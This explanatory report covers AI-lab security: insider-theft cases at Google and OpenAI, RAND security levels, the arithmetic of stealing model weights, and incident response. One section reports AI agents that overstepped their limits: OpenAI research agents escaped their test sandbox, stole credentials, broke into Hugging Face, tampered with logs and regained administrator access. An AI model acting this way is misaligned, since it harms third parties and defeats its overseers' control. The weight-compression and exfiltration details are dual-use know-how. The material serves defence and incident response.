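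On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts it at $25,000. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, he was appealing in October 2026, when the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network.

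### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of secretly recording meetings there. He has pleaded not guilty. Most of what follows is the prosecution's account, which no jury has heard yet.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* describes it as a small circuit board with a microphone, of a model that Amazon listed for $24. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it around 28 September and encrypted its contents. The company recovered no files from the memory card, the room had no camera, and there was no witness.

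Chatbot queries linked the device to a household. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using an account associated with Alfozan's wife asked how to build a continuous audio recorder, improve "live listening" and encrypt a memory card. On 27 and 28 September the user also asked about this particular recorder and gave its MAC address, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). A MAC address is an identifier, meant to be unique, that a manufacturer assigns to a piece of network hardware. The other questions might fit many hobby projects, but whoever typed the address two days before the discovery almost certainly had the device or its technical details.

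That does not establish who was typing, but other records point to Alfozan. Citing the complaint, Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* reports that he had asked an office AI tool where OpenAI's leaders met, and that between 17 August and 16 September he used it to ask about meeting rooms and their availability. Cameras elsewhere in the building recorded him near the conference room eight times in September. Each of these has an ordinary explanation, since employees ask about meeting rooms and walk past them, but prosecutors say he had no authority to use this conference room.

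OpenAI's best footage came from a camera its staff put in the room after the hidden recorder was discovered. On 5 October, it recorded Alfozan entering and apparently looking behind the television. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that security staff found his unattended bag in another room the same day, with his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder inside. The second recorder makes an innocent reason for looking behind the television, such as checking a cable, much harder to believe. Because it was in his bag, it also ties the equipment to him rather than to his wife's account.

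The FBI arrested him on 9 October, according to the Justice Department, though The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) gives 8 October. Prosecutors said he and his family had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. His lawyer at the time, William Pernik, replied that the trip predated the accusation.

Prosecutors later told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files, totaling more than 160 hours, on Alfozan's personal laptop. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that prosecutors accuse him of recording dozens of meetings in three weeks of September, including at least one with a foreign government. At a hearing in November, a prosecutor said there were 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of meetings at OpenAI.

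These recordings provide evidence that the empty memory card could not, but the recorder's known history doesn't account for all of them. The recorder spent two days behind a television, which is too short a time to record 160 hours of audio. If the prosecution's total is right, the recorder was also there on earlier occasions, another device made some of the files, or some of the files are unrelated to the room. The files' dates and contents should help settle this at trial.

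Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer who meant nothing worse. That would explain the circuit board and many of the prompts, but not easily the weeks of recordings of other people's meetings, if the recordings are what prosecutors say they are. His motive is much less clear. Prosecutors say that he repeatedly asked Codex about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and that he was in contact with the minister. But he was prominent in Saudi technology circles and had hosted a round table that the minister attended, so contact between them is weak evidence of spying.

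The court refused Alfozan bail on 19 October because of the risk of flight. In a new motion, the defence then said that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for the theory of trade-secret theft or for speculation that he was a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that he was wrong to presume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cites CNBC.

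On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing the prosecutor said Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. This does not contradict the earlier admission, because an engineer may have confidential files without having stolen them. The charge is still intercepting conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, and the defence plans to ask for a delay.

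### Controls and what they miss

Access logs are the cheapest control, since laboratories usually keep them anyway, but their value depends on whether anyone compares them. A badge scan in California is unremarkable unless the same employee's laptop is in China at the time, which is a reason to ask questions. Even then, the explanation may be mundane. Ding's intern testified that colleagues often scanned each other's badges after Google required people to return to the office. An automatic comparison would have flagged Ding, but also many employees who had simply stayed at home.

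Logs narrow the search less when many people have access, as with OpenAI's company-wide Slack channels. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents and that Google had labelled some of them wrongly. Restricting documents also strengthens a laboratory's claim that it tried to keep them secret, but it slows research because engineers have to ask for things they could previously read freely.

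Even if download alerts are rare, most of them can be false alarms. Suppose Google's software flagged only one in 100,000 of the company's six million daily uploads and downloads. Investigators would receive 60 alerts a day, or about 22,000 a year. If 20 of those concerned real thefts, about 999 in every 1,000 would concern innocent employees. An alert can justify a closer look at the records, but on its own it is very weak evidence against anyone. A rule based on where files are going, such as a hundred PDFs to a personal account in one day, would probably have done better against Ding than one based on labels inside the files. However, it would also flag employees sending home personal files, such as payslips and holiday photographs.

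Room sweeps are physical searches for hidden devices. Antena 3 reports that a routine check turned up the recorder at OpenAI. A sweep can only find devices present at the time, and the 160 hours of audio suggest that earlier recording may have gone unnoticed. It also will not find a phone in a participant's pocket. OpenAI installed a camera and waited, which produced important evidence but left the suspect with access in the meantime. A permanent camera in a room where executives discuss secrets would create another risk, because its footage would be a target for theft.

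A departure check is a review of what a departing employee has accessed and copied. Google had a good opportunity to do one when Ding resigned, yet he was still trying to open internal documents two days later. The check has to cover a long period. Ding's main uploads had ended almost eight months before he resigned, so a review of his last 90 days would have missed most of them. Most people who resign have simply found another job, and some will resent a search of their records, though less so if the laboratory applies the same check to everyone.

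It is also better to examine the logs before interviewing a suspect. This can often clear an innocent employee without an interview, and it doesn't warn a guilty one. Fuller spoke to Ding before anyone had established where Ding was or what else he had uploaded, so Fuller had nothing to check Ding's answers against. Asking a suspect to delete files is a bad idea at any stage, because those files may be the evidence.

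### False accusations and suspicion by nationality

The US government's China Initiative shows how badly a search for spies can go. The programme, which targeted Chinese economic espionage, began under the first Trump administration and led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. The Biden administration ended it in 2022. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* describes one of these prosecutions, in which the judge found no evidence that Hu had intended to deceive NASA about research grants. Hu's lawyer said that the FBI, under orders to look for Chinese espionage, had "concocted a crime where one did not exist". The acquittal lends this claim some weight, though a defence lawyer can be expected to make it.

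In April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case against Ding if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But he let the charges go to trial, and he later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. The theft convictions rest on Ding's conduct, while the espionage counts required a link to the Chinese state and failed for lack of proof.

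The suggestion of foreign spying came early in Alfozan's case. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of "foreign threats" the week the court unsealed the complaint. By late November prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence of espionage or of work for a foreign government, though they may still find some. Meanwhile, Alfozan has to answer for his Saudi friends, his Saudi investment role and his family in the kingdom, the kind of connections many expatriates have. He was also OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so a search of the staff for Saudi contacts would have led to him whether or not he had hidden anything.

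Nationality is a poor filter for practical reasons too. AI laboratories employ many foreign-born researchers, almost none of whom are spies, and watching them more closely leaves less attention for a citizen who sells secrets for money. The unusual acts in these two cases were bulk uploads to a personal account, a borrowed badge and a recorder behind a television, all of which a laboratory can look for without knowing anyone's nationality.

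Distrust harms security as well as morale. Google learned about Ding's start-up because someone chose to tell it, and employees who expect an unfair investigation may not report their suspicions about a colleague. Heavy monitoring can also deter or expose staff who want to report wrongdoing in the public interest. A laboratory can limit the harm by restricting knowledge of an inquiry to a few people, recording why it began, and telling an employee plainly when it has cleared them.

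## Judging whether a laboratory's security is good enough

Whether a laboratory's security is good enough depends on which attackers it has to stop, because every laboratory's defences would fail against some attacker. RAND's scale has five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5, and five matching security levels, called SL1 to SL5 for model weights and ISL1 to ISL5 for algorithmic insights. A system at level 3 can probably stop attackers of class OC3 and below.

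### The five attacker classes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took over the definitions that RAND had written for weights. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting advantages | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
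| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for their few top priorities |

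The classes describe operations, so the same attackers can run operations of different classes. A capable hacking group that tries the obvious ways into a laboratory and a hundred other targets is running an OC2 operation. An OC4 operation has only ten times the budget of an OC3 operation, but it also has powers that a criminal gang lacks, such as a state's power to order a telephone company to intercept a researcher's calls. A laboratory can face an OC4 operation without being a state's top target, since RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 of them a year.

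### What each level adds

The levels are cumulative. For weights, RAND's main additions are these:

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Access controls, multi-factor sign-in, regular software updates, basic training for staff |
| SL2 | Storage on servers only, logs of all sensitive access, compulsory outside reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | A few central stores, interfaces that resist copying, searches for hidden devices, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
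| SL4 | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, protection of weights while a processor is using them, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, strict limits on hardware suppliers, protection for executives, eight independent layers |

SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice and isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. A company could therefore fully meet SL2 and still lose documents to an engineer like Linwei Ding.

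The layers matter because at SL3 and above a laboratory has to assume that an attacker will get past at least one defense. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of breaking each layer, and the layers were independent, the chance of breaking all of them would be one in 100 with two layers and one in 10,000 with four. The layers are not independent if one administrator's password opens all four, because an attacker who obtains it can get past them all.

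Each insight level includes the measures of the matching weight level and adds others. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, ISL1 and ISL2 are security hygiene that costs little. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separate network segments and checks on suppliers. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers may work in isolated rooms that block stray signals from equipment, be vetted to government standards, and accept restrictions on travel and communication. A laboratory can aim for different levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if it thinks spies are more likely to want the weights.

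RAND intends its lists as estimates of the minimum required, not as a compliance standard. Strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another, so excellent software security is of little use if a second copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded server. A laboratory has to protect a model during training, research, internal use and public service, and on any customer's premises where it runs. A single security level for a whole company can hide large differences between these settings. A company described as "just below level 3" could lack one minor measure, or it could be open to a break-in by a competent gang.

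The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Their opinions ranged from thinking SL3's measures would be enough against every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore harder to assess than a claim to have reached SL2, even for an assessor with full access to the company.

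### Where governments may have to help

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that laboratories would need help from the national security community to achieve it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some measures at ISL4 may also require government involvement. Vetting is one example, because a company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts. A government may also know which suppliers a foreign agency has compromised.

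Some of this work takes years, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise laboratories that may eventually need the top levels to start planning buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now. Arnold (2025) makes a similar argument more forcefully in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He points out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve within months, and wants the US to treat laboratories as strategic national assets. His point about lead times holds even if his expectations about AI prove wrong, because a laboratory can drop an unnecessary restriction much faster than it can build a shielded facility. Closer ties with the state are harder to reverse, and a government that helps to guard a model may also gain opportunities to take or control it.

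### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. An outsider would need to see the assessments to know whether the assessors had checked for the measures on RAND's list or tried to break in.

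Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

Anthropic's own admission is better evidence, because the company had little reason to understate its security. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. RAND puts insiders in OC3 and most state operations in OC4, so the admission fits a rating at or slightly below SL3. Which of the two is unclear, since a sophisticated insider working for a foreign state might count as more than an OC3 attacker.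 SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates the report to 14 August, so the weakness was public almost four months before the newspaper's article.

In their reported replies, the companies don't dispute the rating. The Greek news site Protothema reports that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic agreed that defending against advanced state attackers needed more investment, and called it a matter of national security on which government and industry had to cooperate. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, an Anthropic spokesperson also said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. These steps are concrete, but they don't show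 how well the defences now work.

The rating is hard to compare with the laboratories' own promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commit each company to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies often specified which attackers a model should be safe from, but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has installed a particular control than whether it could withstand a particular intelligence agency.

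Anthropic added in August that no leading AI developer had reached the required security level. This is useful context but a weak defence, because the company disclosed in the same report that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The public learned about the security gap through disclosure, but disclosure did not close it, which supports Arnold's objection to relying on transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed making transparency compulsory.

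The rating also looks poor against RAND's original timetable. When RAND (2024) announced its study of model weights that May, it listed seven priorities, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, attack tests by outsiders and insider-threat programmes. Few laboratories had adopted them widely, but RAND thought all seven were feasible within a year. Most belong to SL3 or below. If the ratings are right, either RAND was too optimistic or the companies put other work first.

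The reported ratings concern weights, so they don't measure how well either company protects its insights. Both companies say that the intruders, Hacktron and Cathedral, did not reach weights, which is compatible with SL3 protection for weights and much weaker protection for everything else. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems. Evaluators with such access could report separately on each asset without publishing details that would help an attacker.

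### Limits on outbound traffic

One SL4 measure is simple enough to work through with arithmetic. A server that answers users' questions normally sends out far less data than its weights contain. If the hardware cannot exceed a fixed rate, even a thief who controls all the software has to wait:

Transfer time = file size ÷ (compression factor × permitted rate)

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or two million megabytes, and the limit is one megabyte per second. Copying them uncompressed takes two million seconds, or about 23 days. If the thief first compresses them 16-fold, copying takes 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours.

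| Permitted rate | Uncompressed | Compressed 5-fold | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 2.3 days | 11 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 4.6 days | 35 hours |
| 0.1 MB/s | 231 days | 46 days | 14 days |

The delay is only useful if someone notices the theft before the transfer finishes. With a 10% chance of detection each day, the laboratory would have about a 91% chance of catching the 23-day transfer but only a 14% chance of catching the 35-hour one. The limit also has to apply to all the servers combined, because a thief with access to ten of them could otherwise take a tenth of the file from each.

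RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it incredibly useful and easy to reconcile with legitimate use, while others thought it both ineffective and very harmful to the service. Who is right probably depends partly on what the service sends. At six bytes per English word, one megabyte per second is enough for about 170,000 words per second, or a great many conversations, but for only one high-definition video stream at five megabits per second.

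### How far a thief could compress a model

Companies already compress models, typically two- to fourfold, to make them cheaper to run. A thief may be able to compress a model further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to run efficiently and the thief can repair damage later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much smaller such a copy could be. They replaced groups of weights with approximate values from a shared table, then trained the reconstructed model further to restore its abilities.

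They tried this on two small Qwen2 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The compression factors below assume 16 bits per original weight.

| Model | Compression | MMLU score before | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | About 8-fold | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| 1.5 billion | About 14-fold | 56.5% | 54.9% |
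| 1.5 billion | About 28-fold | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| 7 billion | About 5-fold | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| 7 billion | About 7-fold | 70.5% | 61.2% |
| 7 billion | About 11-fold | 70.5% | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues' claim of 16-fold compression without a loss of performance is based on the second row. The claim is slightly overstated, because the factor is closer to 14, and the model lost 1.6 percentage points and became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary web text. The larger model lost 22 points at a lower compression, but the comparison isn't fair, because it received only 50 million tokens of repair training and the smaller one received a billion. The same training applied to random weights produced scores little better than guessing, so the compressed copies had preserved real knowledge.

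Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that compression of more than 100-fold may be possible. Their evidence is that the reconstructed weights of larger models were numerically closer to the originals. They did not fully test whether a model compressed that far still worked. A defender could reasonably plan for 16-fold compression, but that figure has not been measured on a frontier model.

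They also estimated how much compression would speed up the theft of a model like GPT-4, which they assumed to have 1.8 trillion weights. They imagined an attacker who had already broken into the server and hid the stolen data in ordinary answers to up to 200,000 fake accounts. By their formula, the attacker would need 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, to extract the uncompressed model from a text-only service. Compressing the model by a factor of 32 would reduce this to about 188 days. If each user also received one image a day, the uncompressed model would take 118 days and the compressed one less than four.

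The estimate depends heavily on how likely the defender is to detect the attack. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day, which gives the attacker on the text-only service an 83% chance of finishing the compressed transfer. At 1% per day, the chance of finishing falls to about 15%. Their model also leaves out the possibility that compressing the weights on the victim's own computers, or using more accounts, would attract attention.

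Brown and colleagues tried three defences. The first was additional training that made the weights harder to compress, but it increased the attacker's cost by only 3% to 10%. The second regularly rearranged the weights without changing the model's answers, so that fragments stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, though recovering the whole model was much harder. Brown and colleagues preferred the third, a forensic watermark, which can help identify a stolen model but doesn't prevent the theft. They also discussed upload limits but didn't test them. They suggested separating the servers that hold a language model from those that send images and sound to users, so that the first group could have a low limit suited to text.

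### Security against speed

Such measures cost money and can slow research. A Reuters report published by NDTV describes a dispute about this at OpenAI that began before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. According to five people familiar with the matter, employees warned top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some afterward thought that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

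One complaint was about how many employees could read the shared code repository that Hacktron's researchers later reached. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. Both sides may be right, since a repository can reveal too much even if the most valuable material is somewhere else. A list of what a newly hired engineer can open would be better evidence than either general statement.

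Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools without anyone checking the changes. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, an executive newly in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems, reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters's sources. This is a large commitment, and it also suggests that OpenAI had a lot to fix.

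Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. Whether or not that is true, they have strong reasons not to slow down. The delay would hurt their own laboratory, while much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. This is an argument for holding all laboratories to the same security requirement, and Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that laboratories should have to do a lot more. But a domestic rule would not slow foreign competitors.

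There are also reasonable arguments for open research inside a company. AI grew out of academia, and Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open culture to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs. A researcher who can read another team's work may notice an error or a useful connection that nobody would have thought to ask about. These benefits are hard to measure, and managers who see only the security risk could easily undervalue them.

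Because insights leak so easily, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues favour compartmentalisation, which reduces the number of people who know a whole method and the number of devices that hold it. Suppose that each employee's account has a one in 1,000 chance of compromise in a given year. If 500 employees can read a training recipe, an intruder has about a 39% chance of getting into at least one of their accounts. With 20 readers, the chance is about 2%. Cutting the number to ten lowers it by only one more percentage point, and might exclude somebody who needs the recipe. The first restrictions are therefore likely to reduce risk the most relative to the disruption they cause.

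The restrictions also have to cover AI tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access could reveal restricted material to an employee not authorized to see it. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan used one of OpenAI's internal AI tools to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. A laboratory can reduce this risk by giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it.

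The conflict is milder for weights, because a copy-resistant interface lets researchers keep using a model without access to the weight file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let laboratories decide which insights deserve protection. Imposing ISL4 on a technique that the company plans to publish next month makes little sense.

### Known thefts of weights

RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had irreversibly leaked. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a leak that Mistral confirmed in January 2024. A model can leak without a breach, so neither case alone is evidence that an intruder defeated a company's defences.

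Ynet notes that the *Financial Times* report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. OpenAI and Anthropic also say that the intruders described earlier did not reach any weights. This is some evidence that the weights are better protected than the companies' messages and business systems. It is weaker evidence that no state has taken the weights, because state intrusions rarely become public.

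## Containing a breach and reconstructing what happened

When a laboratory finds an intruder in its systems, its staff have to stop the attack and find out what happened, and doing one can hinder the other. For example, switching off a server stops the intruder but erases the evidence in its memory, while leaving it running may let the intruder continue. A workable order is to confirm the breach, isolate the affected systems, save the evidence that will soon be lost, copy the logs, revoke stolen credentials, check for tampering, build a timeline and restore service. In practice, these steps overlap. NIST's current guidance on incident response, the 2025 revision of its Special Publication 800-61, groups this work under detection, response and recovery, and leaves the detailed steps to each organisation.

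The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good worked example because both Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, have published accounts. Many copies of the models were working as agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. They escaped through flaws in Artifactory, a software package store that OpenAI ran for them, and got into Hugging Face with the help of credentials that other people had exposed online. The table combines Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) with the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

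| Date | The agents | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator access to Artifactory | | Receives an alert, traces it to the test and lets the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overload Artifactory | | Finds the compromise, rebuilds Artifactory and restarts the tests |
| 8–10 July | Reach the internet and collect exposed credentials | | Does not notice |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | Detects the intrusion and cuts off access | Does not notice |
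| 16–17 July | | Announces an attack by an unknown party | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Break into more of OpenAI's own systems | | Receives an alert and stops the tests |
| 20–21 July | | Compares evidence with OpenAI | Concludes that its own agents were responsible and says so publicly |

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also read 956 secrets, such as access keys, that OpenAI had stored for its own systems. OpenAI says this later activity was not part of the events that led to the Hugging Face breach.

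### Confirming the breach and isolating systems

Confirming a breach means establishing that an alert reflects real unauthorised activity. Declaring a breach too early may halt legitimate work over a false alarm, but waiting for certainty gives the intruder more time. Hugging Face noticed the attack through software that uses a language model to sort security signals, several of which together pointed to a compromise. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the timing slowed the response.

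OpenAI had much earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Responders correctly traced the probing to the test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. They didn't treat it as a breach, perhaps because the source was their own company's experiment rather than an outsider.

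OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule is sensible where a pause causes little disruption, as is usually the case for a test. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is plausible, but the people making it already knew what to look for.

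Isolating a system means cutting its connections without switching it off. Doing this before responders know the extent of the breach may warn an intruder who still has another way in, but waiting gives the intruder time to spread. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, the agents read the 956 secrets at about 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Stopping the tests within two hours of the alert would probably have protected the secrets, which included credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool.

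An AI intruder can also run in many copies at once, and responders have to find them all. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models involved by 23 July, then found another version on 29 July. Partial measures may only prompt a new attempt. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, describes agents whose access to Hugging Face had stopped working. One decided to wait until the service recovered, and another considered creating a new access token.

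### Preserving evidence

Volatile evidence is information that disappears when a machine restarts or resumes normal work, such as the contents of memory, the list of running programs and open network connections. If responders collect it before isolating the machine, the intruder can still change it as they copy, but if they wait a day, it may no longer exist. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from short-lived environments, and when OpenAI's systems reset one, they could erase the most recent part of that agent's transcript.

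OpenAI preserved evidence well on 5 July, when it took the compromised Artifactory offline and kept its storage intact before starting a replacement. Its later copy of the message board is less reliable as evidence because OpenAI collected it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access that might have let them alter or delete messages. METR found attempts to do so but no successes. It thought significant changes were unlikely but couldn't rule them out, partly because it had no transcripts from 19 July.

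Hashing OpenAI's copy could not show whether the logs had been changed before the copy was made. But if responders copy the logs too early, the copy omits whatever the intruder does next. They can avoid much of this problem by making several copies over time and hashing each one. Better still, they can send logs continuously to a separate system that an intruder cannot write to. Some of OpenAI's agents found log files inside their own environments and tampered with them, but correctly suspected that the real record was somewhere else. With a physical device, such as the recorder in the Alfozan case, an examiner should likewise copy the memory before trying to decrypt it.

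The evidence also includes staff emails and messages, such as any in which employees decided to let the June test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents. A company that receives such a request has to suspend its routine deletion of old messages as well as protect its server logs.

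### Revoking credentials and checking for tampering

If responders replace a stolen password while the intruder still controls the system, the intruder may steal the new one, but if they wait too long, the intruder can log back in with the old one. Hugging Face removed the intruder from its systems, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the credentials it knew were affected and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens.

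Changing passwords is not enough if the intruder can issue new credentials. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign proof of administrator access. Six days later, agents running on a different OpenAI model found copies of the key material in a readable part of Artifactory's storage and used it to make themselves administrators again. They did not need a hidden program to get back in. Responders in this position have to replace the signing key and look for copies of it.

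Responders should keep a protected record of what they revoke. Hugging Face could later tell OpenAI that it had already replaced two of the credentials in the agents' files, and that fact turned out to be important evidence.

An intruder can add things to a system as well as remove them. To check whether a model's weights have been altered, a laboratory can compare their hash with one it recorded before the breach and stored elsewhere. For code, it can review recent changes and rebuild the software from a trusted version. If the laboratory runs these checks before the intruder is gone, the results may be out of date an hour later, but if it waits too long, altered software may reach users.

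Hugging Face said it had found no tampering with public models or datasets and had verified that its published software was clean. According to OpenAI, agents had changed one private code repository and proposed the change, but nobody merged or released it. Agents also replaced a trusted software package in OpenAI's storage with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems had run the substitute.

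Training can also make a model unsafe in ways that hashes would not detect. OpenAI had trained its research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and its later review found that training had rewarded some forms of cheating and unauthorised probing. Nobody altered the weight file afterwards, but even an intact copy was unsafe to return to use because the training had made the model more inclined to do these things.

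### Building the timeline

Hugging Face had to put more than 17,000 recorded events in order. The daily totals in the company's later timeline add up to 17,613, according to the blogger Dubach. Hugging Face gave the log to AI agents, which reconstructed the sequence, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their providers' online services. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

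METR had the same trouble when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack, but OpenAI could turn off the relevant safeguards. Hugging Face did not have that option during the emergency. ITPro reports that OpenAI later added the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders greater access. Hugging Face recommends that other companies choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

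Responders still have to check the model's work, and Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for its reconstruction. If they check 300 randomly chosen events and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the model has misread fewer than 1% of all events. In a log of 17,000 events, that still allows for up to 170 errors, so they should also check every event that an important conclusion depends on, such as each download of private code.

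Some of the evidence lay outside both companies. The agents had used a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform (quoted in Willison, 2026). Agents had also stored stolen material in someone's account with an unnamed storage service.

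A timeline published too early may need correction. Hugging Face's first disclosure, for example, mentioned internal datasets and credentials but not the private code repositories. However, waiting for a complete timeline would have left users unaware for weeks that they should replace their tokens. Any legal deadline for disclosure is a further reason not to wait. A dated preliminary account that separates confirmed facts from open questions mostly avoids both problems.

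### Restoring service

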